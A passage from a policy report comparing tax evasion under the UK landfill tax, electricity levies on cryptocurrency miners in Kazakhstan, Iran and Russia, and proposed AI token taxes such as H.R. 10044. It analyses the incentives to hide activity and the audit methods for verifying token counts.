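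Wales uses the tax itself as a penalty by charging a higher rate for waste at unauthorised sites. From April 2024 that rate was £155.55 a tonne, one and a half times the standard rate (Welsh Government, 2023). In England, an unlicensed operator caught with mixed waste owes the same tax as a legal landfill would, so any deterrent has to come from other penalties. The Treasury's 2025 consultation proposed doubling the rate for such sites. If no other penalty applied, evasion would become unprofitable on average once the chance of detection passed two-thirds at the Welsh multiple, or one-half at a doubled rate.

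The tax can also hinder clean-up, because waste removed from an illegal site usually has to go to a legal landfill, where it is taxed. At today's standard rate, the tax on 30,000 tonnes would be £3.9 million. Circular Online's *Environment Agency to receive £45m as part of waste crime action plan* reports that the government intends to give councils a rebate.

### Did the tax cause the crime?

The Lords committee says that the tax increased the incentive for waste crime and drew organised criminals into the industry. The first claim is clear from the rates. But the committee did not compare dumping before and after a rate increase, and the official figures do not show a simple link. The tax gap rose from 17.1% in 2020–21 to 34.8% in 2023–24, although governments had raised the standard rate only in line with inflation since 2014. Better detection may explain some of the rise, and weaker enforcement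 or more organised crime could explain the rest.

The research companies Ipsos and UCL Consultants studied the rate changes for HMRC. HMRC's *Executive Summary* (2025) reports that a £1 increase in the standard rate was associated with 2,079 fewer tonnes of landfilled municipal waste in each local authority. A 1% increase was associated with 0.68% less landfilled waste from commerce and industry and 2.7% less from construction.

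The study did not find that firms recycled more of their waste as the rate rose. Dumping could explain this, but so could firms producing less waste or using it to fill old quarries. The study did not measure illegal disposal. Its results for firms also rest on only five years of national data between 2010 and 2018, with none from before the tax began.

A high per-unit charge does not always cause this much evasion. Excise duties on alcohol, tobacco and fuel are also mostly per-unit charges, yet HMRC puts their combined tax gap at 5.5%. Cigarette smugglers have to find buyers, while illegal waste sites are paid to take waste in. Excise duty also applies mainly to goods from producers and importers that the authorities license and inspect, whereas waste has passed through many carriers that were barely checked. Dumping would save money even without the tax, because a legal landfill also charges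 to cover its own costs.

Sigman's study of dumped oil in the United States offers better evidence on cause, because it found that disposal costs, state restrictions and enforcement all affected dumping. Much used oil comes from garages and factories, so the study covers businesses too. In Britain, legal disposal became much more expensive while the risk of punishment stayed low. Both are likely to increase dumping, so the British figures alone are not enough to separate their effects.

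Sigman's results are also limited because they rest on reported incidents. States that watch more closely may discover more incidents, which would make enforcement look less effective than it is. A moderate tax might also cause less dumping than the state restrictions on disposal did, because restrictions can leave a business with no convenient legal option, while a tax keeps that option available at a higher price.

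Defra acknowledges in the Waste Crime Action Plan that the causes of waste crime in England are "not yet fully understood", and plans to commission research on them. Comparing England with Wales could help, because both had the same standard rate in 2024 but Wales charged unauthorised sites 50% more.

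## Electricity charges on cryptocurrency miners in Kazakhstan, Iran and Russia

Charges on cryptocurrency mining are the nearest precedent for fees on AI compute. Miners run specialised chips day and night to solve mathematical puzzles and earn new coins, usually Bitcoin. Kazakhstan charges them a levy on every kilowatt-hour, Iran sells licensed miners power at a special tariff, and Russia makes commercial miners register and taxes their income. Officials in all three countries have estimated that a large part of the industry was hidden from them.

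### Kazakhstan: hidden mining came before the levy

Miners moved to Kazakhstan in large numbers in 2021, when China banned mining. That November, Kazakhstan's vice minister of energy said that electricity demand had grown by about 8%, or 1,000 to 1,200 megawatts, in ten months, compared with the usual 1% to 2% a year. The Astana Times' *Kazakh Government Calls for Increased Regulation of Crypto Mining Industry* reports that he mainly blamed "grey" miners, who operated illegally.

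Estimates of unregistered miners' share of the electricity used for crypto mining in Kazakhstan varied widely. The energy minister said that registered miners used over 600 megawatts and that officials had identified another 340 used by unregistered ("grey") miners, according to The Block's *Following energy shortage, Kazakhstan is reining in 2021's stampede of crypto miners*. Those figures put the unregistered share at a little over a third. But Fortune (2021) reported a government estimate that illegal farms might use twice as much as registered ones, which would make the share two-thirds.

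The levy began on 1 January 2022, so none of these miners was avoiding a charge they already owed. Parliament had passed it in June 2021, however, so some may have stayed unregistered because they expected it. The first rate was 1 tenge, or about 0.23 US cents, per kilowatt-hour, according to PwC's *A tax on digital mining has been introduced in Kazakhstan*.

Bitcoin News' *Kazakhstan Makes $1.5 Million From Crypto Mining Sector in Q1* reports the first receipts, for the first three months of 2022. If all of that money came from the levy, the receipts suggest that miners declared about 650 million kilowatt-hours of use, an average of 300 megawatts. That is half of what registered miners had reportedly used before.

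Evasion could explain the drop, but so could the power cuts, since miners owe no levy when they have no electricity. QazaqGreen (2022) reported that the grid operator, KEGOC, cancelled all planned supplies to miners from 24 to 31 January. KEGOC also limited miners' power by 380 megawatts. Some of the first quarter's payments may also have arrived later.

The government used the grid to look for unregistered sites. In three days that February, teams from the energy ministry and the police stopped 34 illegal sites that drew a combined 202 megawatts, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Alikhan Smailov instructs to take decisive action against grey mining*. The average site drew about 6 megawatts, enough for well over a thousand machines.

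Some miners drew power through another customer's connection. In November 2021, energy inspectors found containers of mining equipment on the premises of a transformer maintenance firm, which KEGOC supplied under a contract with a declared capacity of 0.3 megawatts. The equipment belonged to a different company. An authority that only checks its list of registered miners would miss such a site, but comparing actual with declared consumption might reveal it.

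### The levy as a share of the power bill

In January 2023 Kazakhstan replaced the single rate with a levy that was higher for cheaper electricity. Qazmonitor lists most of the price bands. The last two columns below add the levy to a price in the middle of each band, or to 25 tenge in the highest band.

| Price of power, tenge per kWh | Levy, tenge per kWh | Power plus levy | Levy's share of the total |
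|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 | 10 | 17.5 | 57% |
| 10–15 | 7 | 19.5 | 36% |
| 15–20 | 5 | 22.5 | 22% |
| 20–25 | 3 | 25.5 | 12% |
| 25 and above | 1 | 26 | 4% |

The bill thus more than doubled for a miner paying 7.5 tenge for power. The Astana Times reported that the top rate, charged on the cheapest power, was 25 tenge. The scale removed most of the advantage of cheap electricity, which is the main thing miners look for when choosing a location.

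The steps also gave miners a reason to pay more for power. A miner paying 9.90 tenge owed a levy of 10, for a total of 19.90, while one paying 10.10 owed a levy of 7, for a total of 17.10. A miner and a power supplier could both gain by agreeing on a price just above the step. This was lawful avoidance if the miner really paid the higher price, but evasion if the supplier secretly refunded the difference.

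From 2023, miners without a working meter also paid 25 tenge per kilowatt-hour, according to PwC's *New package of amendments to the Tax Code* (2022). If this was the only penalty and it applied to all the power a miner had hidden, hiding it would, on average, stop saving money once the chance of detection passed 40% for a miner who normally owed 10 tenge, or 28% for one who owed 7. Miners on the cheapest power owed 25 tenge with or without a meter, so the penalty did not deter them from hiding their use.

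Kazakhstan has since gone back to a low rate. Miners now pay 2 tenge per kilowatt-hour, or 1 tenge for power from renewable sources or their own generators, according to Unicase's *Taxation of Mining and Cryptocurrency Circulation in Kazakhstan. Part II* (2026). The rate without a working meter is still 25 tenge, so on the same assumptions an 8% chance of detection is enough to make hiding unprofitable.

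Electricity prices vary widely within Kazakhstan. The energy ministry's 2026 price ceilings for generating companies range from 1.46 to 56.63 tenge per kilowatt-hour, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Turns to Strategic Mining to Boost Crypto Reserves* (2026). For a miner who pays 20 tenge, the levy is 9% of the power bill. Daniyar Mubarakov, who heads the miners' association, said in an April 2025 interview with Interfax-Kazakhstan, *Kazakhstan Is Shifting from Restricting Cryptocurrency Mining to Its Developing*, that electricity makes up 80% of the cost of producing a Bitcoin. At that share, the levy would be about 7% of the miner's total costs.

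### Licences, quotas and a shrinking register

Kazakhstan's president signed a law on digital assets in February 2023, and it took effect that April, according to Morgan Lewis' *Kazakhstan Introduces New Regulation of Digital Assets* (2023). Miners now need a licence. They can buy electricity only within quotas set by the energy ministry and from a limited number of sources, including imports, renewable energy and their own generators (KPMG, 2023).

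The number of registered miners fell from 195 in 2022 to 55 in 2024, according to Mubarakov. Licensed companies blamed the levy. In October 2023, Binance (2023) carried a report on their letter to the president, in which they said that the higher charge had pushed Kazakhstan out of the leading mining countries and might end the industry.

The companies stood to gain from a lower levy, and many other things had changed at the same time. Khodjayev (2023), in *How cryptocurrency mining froze a Kazakh city*, attributes the end of the boom to heavy regulation, which the country's energy shortage had made urgent. The miner Xive had shut down because of the shortage in 2021, before anyone owed the levy. The register does not show whether the 140 missing firms closed, left the country, merged or went into hiding.

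Judging by later figures, the levy played a smaller role. Valiyeva reports in *Kazakhstan Collected 35 Billion Tenge From Legal Crypto Miners* that licensed miners produced about 3,400 Bitcoins in 2024 and 2,300 in 2025. The Bitcoin network halved its reward for miners in April 2024. That alone would have cut output by about a quarter between 2024 and 2025 for a miner with a constant share of the world's mining power. But output fell again to 519.5 Bitcoins in the first five months of 2026, 46% below the 2025 pace, although there was no further halving and the levy did not change. The number of registered companies rose to 78.

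Licensed miners are now easier to check because they share their work through accredited companies called mining pools, which tell the tax authorities each month how many coins each miner received. A machine of a given type needs a fairly predictable amount of electricity to earn a coin, so a miner who receives many coins but reports little electricity use should stand out. This is third-party reporting, like an employer's report of wages, but it covers only miners who use an accredited pool.

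In July 2026 Kazakhstan also began rewarding miners for staying on the books. Its rules on strategic digital mining let approved miners buy power directly from a large coal plant under ten-year contracts, at no more than the plant's price ceiling. In return, miners hand over 10% of the coins left after electricity costs. If a miner causes its consumption to differ from the approved amount by 5% or more, officials reduce its supply. Applicants must own a site of at least 150 megawatts, which excludes smaller miners, who are easier to overlook. The total quota is 300 megawatts, so only two sites of the minimum size could run at full power.

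### Iran: a special tariff beside a subsidised one

Iran legalised mining in 2019. It required miners to register and pay the country's export price for electricity, then cut their tariff by 47% in 2020, according to the Middle East Institute. Households, farms and factories pay subsidised prices that are among the lowest in the world. Ynetnews' *The black market drain* reports that illegal miners use these customers' connections and pay a fraction of the licensed price, or bypass the meter.

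Iran charges licensed miners more for electricity than other users. The gap between the two prices works like a levy, though it isn't a separate charge, because a hidden miner saves the difference on every kilowatt-hour. Iran could shrink that saving by lowering the price for licensed miners, as it did in 2020, or by raising the price for everyone else.

| Official estimates for Iran | 2021 | 2025 |
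|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed share of mining | 85% | 95% |
| Power used by all miners | about 1,390 MW (implied) | 1,400 MW |
| Power used by licensed miners | 209 MW | about 70 MW (implied) |

The 2021 figures come from Fortune (2021), which reported that Iran had 50 licensed mining centres. The later figures come from the head of Tehran province's electricity distributor, as quoted by CoinGeek. The implied figures assume that the unlicensed share refers to power rather than to machines or sites. If that is correct, total use hardly changed while licensed use fell by two-thirds. The estimates are rough, and officials explaining blackouts may be tempted to overstate illegal mining.

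Licensed miners also lost the right to operate for months at a time. The government ordered them to shut down in May 2021, let them resume in September, and stopped them again when winter raised demand for heating. It imposed another ban from June 2022 until the end of that summer, according to *Iranian Power Utility Tavanir Vows Severe Measures Against Unlicensed Crypto Miners*. A miner who obeyed a four-month ban lost a third of a year's output, regardless of the tariff. A hidden miner could keep running, so the bans gave miners a reason to hide when the grid was shortest of power.

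Iranian authorities find illegal sites through sudden voltage drops, complaints and tip-offs. Intelligence agents have also joined the search, and Naharnet (2024) reported that the state electricity company would offer $725 for information about an unlicensed farm. Miners respond by spreading their machines over several properties. In Alborz province, inspectors closed 26 farms between March and June 2025 but seized only 168 machines, about six per farm, according to Iran International.

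The main penalty in these cases is seizure of the equipment. Iran's 427,000 machines use an average of 3.3 kilowatts each, so a machine running all year uses about 29,000 kilowatt-hours. If the licensed tariff were 5 cents per kilowatt-hour above the subsidised one, hiding a machine would save its owner about $1,400 a year. If the machine were worth $3,000, the authorities would have to seize nearly half of all hidden machines each year for the expected loss to equal the saving.

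Seizures in Iran have recovered only a small share of the mining machines that officials believe were running in 2025. WANA reported that the campaign in Tehran province had found 1,465 machines at 104 farms, which is about 0.3% of the estimated national total. An earlier nationwide haul of 45,000 machines was about a tenth of that total.

### Russia: a register without a levy on power

Russia legalised mining in November 2024 without putting a special charge on miners' electricity. It taxes miners on the market value of the coins they mine minus the cost of mining them, according to a memo from Russia's Federal Tax Service. Companies and sole traders must join a register. Individuals need not register if they use no more than 6,000 kilowatt-hours a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Russia Tax Agency Announces Income Declaration Submission Deadline for Individual Entrepreneurs,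 Miners* (2026), but they must still declare their income. That limit allows a continuous load of about 8 kilowatts, enough to run two mining machines of the average size in Iran.

About 1,000 miners in Russia had registered by May 2025, Brave New Coin reported. A deputy finance minister said the following month that this was only about 30% of miners, according to Finance Magnates' *Unregistered Crypto Mining in Russia May Soon Come With Up to 2 Years of Forced Labor*.

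A year later, in May 2026, the head of a committee in the Duma, Russia's lower house of parliament, counted about 5,500 legal miners and more than 190,000 illegal ones, Acsour reported. The number of registered miners had more than quintupled, but these figures would put the registered share below 3%. The two officials probably counted different groups. The later total may include many people with a few machines at home, while the earlier one seems to cover mainly businesses. Neither figure measures how much electricity the unregistered miners used.

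Bans explain some of the hidden mining. Russia's government has prohibited mining in ten regions until March 2031, according to Москва 24's *Криптомайнинг в Московском регионе предложили запретить с 1 июля* (2026). CNews' *В Москве запретили заниматься майнингом* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government also banned it in Moscow, the surrounding region and parts of Kursk region until the end of 2032. A miner in these areas can't become legal by paying a charge, and must stop, move or hide. The industry still grew by 44% in 2025, according to www1.ru (2025), so many miners evidently found somewhere to operate despite the restrictions.

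A Russian draft law from December 2025 would introduce harsher penalties for unregistered mining, with up to two years of forced labour, and up to five years in prison and a fine of up to 2.5 million roubles for organised groups or very large incomes. In July 2026 the Duma gave a first reading to a different bill, which concerns trade in cryptocurrency rather than mining as such. It would make unlawfully organising the circulation of digital currency a crime from July 2027, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *За незаконный оборот криптовалюты предлагают привлекать к уголовной ответственности* (2026).

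Russia combines electricity data with other records to find unregistered miners. Its energy, tax and digital authorities built a register of mining equipment, which launched in 2025, according to The Block's *Russia rolls out crypto mining equipment registry amid crackdown on illegal miners* (2025). The tax service and prosecutors also receive reports of unusual electricity consumption in residential areas, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *В Центробанке призвали не заниматься домашним майнингом криптовалют* (2026). CNews' *У депутата обнаружена нелегальная майнинг-ферма, замаскированная под пасеку* (2026) describes a different problem at a remote site in Krasnoyarsk, where a local politician's company allegedly ran a mining farm in a forest and passed it off as an apiary. The authorities froze the assets of the politician and a business partner.

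RuNews24 reports in *Конец нелегальному майнингу* (2026) that Russia's competition authority drafted a law in September 2026 to stop operators of mining sites from also generating or transmitting electricity. The law's stated aim is to stop miners from passing their costs on to ordinary customers. It would also make meter readings more trustworthy, because a power company that owns a mine has a reason to misreport the mine's electricity use.

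### How much of the hiding did charges cause?

The pattern across the three countries does not suggest that per-unit charges are the main cause of hidden mining. Officials in Kazakhstan estimated that a large share of mining was hidden before the levy began, and registration is low in Russia, which has no levy on miners' electricity. Iran fits best, since licensed miners there pay more per kilowatt-hour than hidden ones. But hidden miners' savings depend on the electricity subsidy as much as on the special tariff for licensed miners, and the seasonal bans would have driven miners off the books even if everyone had paid the same price.

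Miners who operate in secret can save more by avoiding other taxes than by avoiding the levy. Kazakhstan taxes companies' income from mining at 20%, so once a miner's profit exceeds 10 tenge per kilowatt-hour, the income tax is higher than the 2-tenge levy. Import tax can be higher still. In 2025, Mubarakov complained about paying 12% value-added tax on new machines that could cost 1.5 million tenge each. At that price the tax is 180,000 tenge per machine, about as much as the levy on a 3.3-kilowatt machine over three years. Most of the roughly 35 billion tenge that Kazakhstan collected from licensed miners between 2023 and May 2026 came from this import tax.

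Kazakh miners also had to sell 75% of their Bitcoins through exchanges in Astana's financial centre, where there were sometimes too few buyers. Mubarakov said the rule had deterred foreign investors from placing machines in the country. Even if the levy were zero, a miner might stay unlicensed to avoid this rule.

Many miners left instead of hiding. Some Kazakh firms moved to Finland, and Mubarakov says that many large companies are moving to Texas because its import taxes are lower. Mining machines are easy to ship and earn the same coins anywhere, so for a large company, moving abroad may cost less than hiding for years. The country loses the revenue whether a firm hides or leaves, but a firm that leaves no longer strains the country's grid.

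A better test would compare hidden consumption before and after each change in Kazakhstan's levy. If the levy led miners to hide their electricity use, unexplained losses on the grid should have risen in 2023, when the charge on cheap power jumped, and fallen after the government cut it. The number of licensed firms recovered from 55 to 78 under the lower rate, but the new licences could equally have gone to newcomers as to miners who had been hiding their use.

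### What carries over to AI data centres

A large AI data centre resembles the sites in Kazakhstan's strategic scheme more than it resembles a grey mining farm. Those sites need at least 150 megawatts at one address, a connection through a high-voltage substation and contracts with two telecoms operators. Other companies therefore know where each site is and roughly how much electricity it uses.

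Having customers also makes an AI company harder to hide than a miner. A miner needs only a low-bandwidth internet connection and can sell coins to strangers, whereas a company that sells access to a model has to advertise, send invoices and respond to requests quickly. The company also depends on a few suppliers for its most advanced chips, and usually on them or their partners for repairs. A firm that runs a model only for its own staff has no customers who might expose it, but it still needs the chips.

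A small AI server is harder to spot, because one with eight high-end chips can draw around 10 kilowatts, as much as three mining machines, and would hardly add to the load of an office building or an existing data centre. Even if a power company notices the increase, its meter doesn't show what the electricity is used for. Kazakhstan dealt with this by forbidding licensed miners to run anything else, including AI servers. The rule keeps measurement simple, but Mubarakov lists it among the restrictions that hold the industry back.

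An owner would also save little by hiding such a server from an electricity charge. At Kazakhstan's rate of 2 tenge per kilowatt-hour, the charge would be about $390 a year, while the chips can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Electricity makes up most of a miner's costs but a much smaller share of an AI company's. A charge on data-centre power, such as the one proposed in the United States, would therefore have to be far higher than Kazakhstan's to give AI companies a comparable reason to hide their servers.

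Metering is a weaker check on data centres that generate their own power, because no outside supplier records the electricity they use, although a gas company may still record the fuel. Kazakhstan charges miners half the usual levy on power from their own generators, which gives them a reason to move away from the grid, where their consumption is easiest to verify.

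## Proposed taxes on AI tokens

A token tax would be tied more directly to AI use than a charge on electricity. Several American politicians and business leaders proposed such a tax in 2026. The most detailed proposal is H.R. 10044, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representative Greg Casar (D-Texas) introduced in August.

No government appears to charge a special tax on tokens yet. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), a May survey, describes many proposals, most of them vague, but no tax in force. H.R. 10044 went to two House committees, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), and Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026) lists it as under deliberation. In September Senator Mark Kelly introduced a separate bill that would impose new taxes on the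 largest technology companies for AI and digital advertising, according to Bramwell's *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026).

General taxes may already cover some token sales. TaxProf Blog explains that a US state's sales tax can apply to tokens if the state classifies them as, for example, remotely accessed software or data processing. About 170 countries also have a value-added tax, which can cover digital services.

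### What H.R. 10044 would tax

The bill would put an annual tax on companies that develop large AI models, sell access to them or modify them, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of its provisions. Each company would calculate two amounts and pay the larger:

token amount = 2% × market value of the tokens it processed

transaction amount = 3% × (revenue from AI services + certain deals with affiliated companies)

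The tax would exempt some research and non-profit uses and would apply to transactions starting one year after the bill became law. The Treasury could suspend or adjust it in a national emergency.

Both amounts are percentages of the price. A fixed-amount tax, like Charlottesville's 80 cents a bag, takes a set sum for each unit. H.R. 10044 is therefore only loosely a token tax, because a company that halved its prices and sold the same number of tokens would owe half as much.

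"The tax starts small, but if unemployment goes up, the tax rate goes up," Casar said, as quoted in Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026). The 2% and 3% rates apply only while unemployment is 5% or lower. To measure unemployment, the bill uses U-4, which adds people who have given up looking for work to the usual count. The revenue would pay for jobs in fields such as child care, elder care and housing construction.

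Unemployment also rises in recessions unrelated to AI, and U-4 does not show the cause. A higher tax rate would also let users save more by leaving the taxed service or hiding their use, at a time when many firms would be short of money.

### Redefining the token

Companies decide how their models divide text into tokens, so they could reduce their token counts by making each token longer. Casar told the New York Times that taxing the higher of two amounts would stop companies from "gaming the system by rapidly changing the definition of a token", according to TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that the bill defines tokens as discrete units of data. That definition would fit a token of almost any length.

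The table shows what a company that sells $100 million of tokens a year would owe at the starting rates, ignoring deals with affiliates.

| Amounts in $ million | Token value declared | AI revenue declared | 2% of token value | 3% of revenue | Tax owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells every token at the market price | 100 | 100 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Makes tokens twice as long and doubles the price of each | 100 | 100 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
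| Also gives away tokens worth $100 million | 200 | 100 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Books half its AI revenue as ordinary software sales | 100 | 50 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Does that and also undervalues its tokens by half | 50 | 50 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Casar is right that the company gains nothing by making its tokens longer. But a tax on the value of tokens would ensure this even without the second measure, because a token that holds twice as much text sells for twice as much. Companies would gain from redefining the token only under a fixed tax per token.

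The double base is more useful against other tactics. It covers tokens that a company gives away or uses itself, if they are worth more than half of what it sells. It also limits what a company can save by mislabeling revenue. For example, a company that sells an office program and an AI assistant for a single price can attribute most of that price to the program. The token amount then applies, and the company still owes two-thirds of the original tax.

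The last row shows how a company could get around both measures. When a company bundles AI with other products, its tokens have no separate price, so someone has to estimate their value. Open-weight tokens on Vercel's gateway cost about an eighth as much as tokens from closed models, so the choice of which to use as a comparison could change the estimate greatly. A company that undervalued its tokens and misdescribed its revenue could cut its tax by half or more.

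Published descriptions of the bill differ on which tokens count. PolicyRisk refers to tokens processed, while the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) refers to tokens sold. If only sold tokens counted, their market value would normally equal the revenue from them, so 2% of that value would be less than 3% of the revenue, and the token amount would hardly ever apply.

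### Open-weight models and job cuts

Under H.R. 10044, a company that deploys an open-weight model pays the tax itself if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to Casar's office. A company could therefore avoid the tax by self-hosting only if it used the model for some other purpose, and its purpose is harder to establish than how much it used the model.

Suppose an insurer processes claims with an open-weight model on its own servers. It dismisses nobody but does not replace the 50 clerks who leave over the next three years. The insurer could say that it would have cut those jobs anyway and that the model helps its remaining staff. A tax inspector would have to show what the insurer would have done without AI. The rule gives the insurer a reason to describe automation as assistance, much as the UK landfill tax gives hauliers a reason to describe mixed waste as soil.

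A self-hosting firm sells no tokens, so it would presumably owe the 2% tax on the estimated value of the tokens it uses. In the earlier example of a $1 fee per million tokens, hiding cost a firm that already had servers $150,000 a year in secrecy and expected penalties. With the same costs and a 2% tax, hiding would save money once the tokens were worth more than $7.5 million a year. At the price ratio on Vercel's gateway, the same number of closed-model tokens would cost about $60 million. Few firms use that much, so the bill's starting rate gives most self-hosting firms little reason to hide their use.

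### Cuban's fixed charge and Weinberg's surcharge

The investor Mark Cuban has proposed charging commercial AI providers less than 50 cents per million tokens, Digital Today reports. He would exempt open-source models and anything people run on their own devices. The charge is meant to save energy by encouraging companies to get more from each token, for example by storing answers for reuse or sending simple questions to smaller models.

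Cuban expects the tax to raise about $10 billion a year at first, which is plausible if most tokens are taxable. Ranbeer's blog post *taxing the machine* puts the market for tokens sold through APIs at about 1.5 quadrillion a month in late 2025. At that volume, a tax of 50 cents per million tokens would raise $9 billion a year. Usage has grown since, but the exemption for open models could remove a large part of the tax base, as these models process more than half of the tokens on Vercel's gateway.

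The exemption would also make the charge easy to avoid. If the exemption covered open models on commercial platforms, a firm could avoid the charge by switching to an open model on the same platform, without buying a server. Hardly anyone would need to break the law, but the government would have to decide which models count as open.

Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed a percentage tax in April 2026. It would add 10% to what companies pay for tokens, roughly the rate employers pay in payroll taxes, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026). The money would go into a protected fund for displaced workers. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that Weinberg's company is willing to pay the tax, and that Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from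 model use.

Other proposals leave the exact rate open. Tom Steyer, then a candidate for governor of California, proposed "a fraction of a cent" for every unit of data that large AI companies process. Mallory McMorrow, a candidate for the US Senate in Michigan, also proposed a fraction of a cent, charged per token. Even one-hundredth of a cent per token is $100 per million tokens, 200 times Cuban's maximum. If legislators set the rate wrong by a few decimal places, the tax could be higher than the price of the service itself.

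### How falling prices change a fixed charge

A charge of 50 cents per million tokens raises the price of a cheap model by a much larger percentage than that of an expensive one. Suppose an expensive model costs $8 per million tokens and a cheap one costs $1, which is about the ratio on Vercel's gateway. The charge adds about 6% to the first price and 50% to the second. A fixed charge thus favours expensive models, even though cheap ones often use less computing power and Cuban wants to save energy.

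The shares would also change quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If token prices fell as fast, the charge would soon exceed the price of both models:

| | Dear model: price per million tokens | Charge as a share of price | Cheap model: price per million tokens | Charge as a share of price |
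|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $8.00 | 6% | $1.00 | 50% |
| After one year | 62 cents | 81% | 7.7 cents | 650% |
| After two years | 4.7 cents | 1,056% | 0.6 cents | 8,450% |

The legislature would have to cut the charge to under 4 cents after one year and to about 0.3 cents after two to keep it at 6% of the expensive model's price. Weinberg's surcharge would stay at 10% without new legislation.

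For an average customer, the burden would probably grow more slowly than the table shows. Epoch AI's estimate tracks the cost of a fixed level of ability, but many customers use the savings to move to better models. The average price per token on Vercel's gateway recently fell by only 23%. A fall of that size would raise the charge on the expensive model from 6% to 8% of the price. For a customer who needed only today's level of ability, the burden would grow at a rate closer to the table's.

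Falling prices can make avoiding a fixed charge more profitable. If cheaper chips and more efficient models also reduce the cost of self-hosting, a firm pays less extra to run its own model but still saves 50 cents on every million tokens. Suppose self-hosting costs $1 more per million tokens than buying access, before the charge, so the firm stays with its provider. If both costs then fall 13-fold, self-hosting costs only 7.7 cents more, and the firm leaves. Under Cuban's exemption for open models, it could do so legally. Without the exemption, it would have the same growing incentive to hide its servers.

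Under a percentage tax, the saving from avoiding the tax shrinks as token prices fall. Revenue would shrink too, unless customers bought enough extra tokens to make up for the lower price. A fixed charge per token would raise more as usage grew, provided users stayed, which is presumably part of its appeal to people who want to raise money.

The AI Daily Brief reports that David Friedman made a similar objection to Cuban's plan. Friedman said token prices had fallen roughly 200-fold a year for two years. He argued that a fixed tax would therefore become confiscatory, and that if the government cut the tax in line with prices, it would raise almost nothing. The same newsletter describes companies cutting back on experiments because token prices are rising. Both can be true if older abilities get cheaper while the newest models cost more.

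Friedman also objected that the same content takes two to three times as many tokens in Mandarin as in English, and 10 to 15 times as many in some languages with little written material online. A fixed charge per token would tax speakers of those languages more for the same text. A percentage tax would add the same share to everyone's bill, but speakers of those languages would still pay more in dollars.

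The fixed charge would also give providers a reason to make each token longer, as the bag fee led Charlottesville households to pack their bags more tightly. Longer tokens can save some computing power because the model takes fewer steps to produce the same text, but the tax owed could fall by much more than the energy used.

### What a firm saves by leaving

Consider a firm that spends $10 million a year on tokens and whose provider passes the whole tax on to it. By moving to an untaxed alternative, the firm would save at most:

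| Tax | Annual saving |
|---|---|
| 2% | $200,000 |
| 3% | $300,000 |
| 10%, as Weinberg proposes | $1 million |
| 50 cents per million tokens, if tokens cost $5 per million | $1 million |
| 50 cents per million tokens, if tokens cost 50 cents per million | $10 million |

A firm that buys $10 million worth of tokens would save $200,000 by avoiding a 2% tax, about enough to employ one engineer. To produce the tokens itself, it would probably need several engineers, as well as servers.

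The firm would also stop paying its provider, so the tax matters only if it changes which option is cheaper. A 2% tax would raise a $10 million annual bill to $10.2 million, changing the decision only for firms whose self-hosting would cost between those two amounts. If self-hosting costs for firms with a $10 million bill before tax were spread evenly between $5 million and $15 million, the tax would cause 2% of them to switch. Half would have a financial reason to switch without any tax.

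How busy a firm keeps its servers can matter much more than the tax. An older Nvidia system of the H200 class produced a million tokens for $4, according to *Token Economics*, from the investor newsletter crackthemarket. If the firm pays its provider $5 per million, its $10 million buys 2 trillion tokens. It could produce them itself for $8 million. But if it kept the servers only half as busy as the $4 figure assumes, the cost would approach $16 million, because a firm pays for idle chips too. That increase is nearly 40 times a tax of $200,000.

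Under H.R. 10044 some of that saving would disappear, because a firm that used an open-weight model to cut workforce costs would still owe 2% of the market value of the open model's tokens. At an eighth of the closed model's price, the same tokens would be worth $1.25 million and the tax would be $25,000. Switching models would therefore lawfully reduce the tax from $300,000, the provider's 3%, to $25,000. Hiding the servers would save the firm only the remaining $25,000.

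If mass unemployment pushed the tax to 20%, the firm would save $2 million by self-hosting, and more firms would have a reason to switch. The tax base would then shrink when the jobs programme needed money most. Firms that already have servers would switch first, since they can move work at little extra cost.

### Who counts the tokens?

A government can collect a token tax only if it can check what companies report. Oxford researchers Irwin, Wu and Barez have set out the most complete plan for collecting one. They would charge the tax at the point of sale, as a percentage of what the provider bills. The money would go to the country where the customer lives, wherever the servers are, and only AI companies above a certain revenue would pay.

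The plan relies on cloud companies, which rent computers to many AI developers, to record tokens, check the developers' figures and report the tax due. Cloud companies already record how much computing their customers use and for what type of work. This check is weaker when the cloud company and the AI developer belong to the same group, as at Google, because the group would be checking its own figures. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same rules to the combined company.

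The cloud company would try up to three kinds of audit, moving to the next if one failed:

1. In a black-box audit, it would verify the token count from its logs, without access to the inner workings of the model.
2. If it could not verify the count, it would apply a norm tax, based on the average number of tokens that a model of that type uses to answer a request.
3. If the norm also failed, the developer would have to show outside auditors how the model produced its output. This is a white-box audit.

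Irwin and colleagues treat white-box audits as a last resort because they expose trade secrets. But they acknowledge that the first two stages are "unsolved problems" and that white-box audits would be needed today. Elsewhere they rate the token tax as highly auditable, on a par with corporation tax, but this rating reflects what they hope research will make possible rather than what an authority could do now.

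A dishonest developer could defeat a black-box audit in several ways. The same word can be encoded as one token or several without changing the text, so the developer could bill the customer for the longer version and report the shorter one. It could also run a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for. Models that reason before they answer are even harder to audit, because they produce tokens that neither the customer nor the auditor sees.

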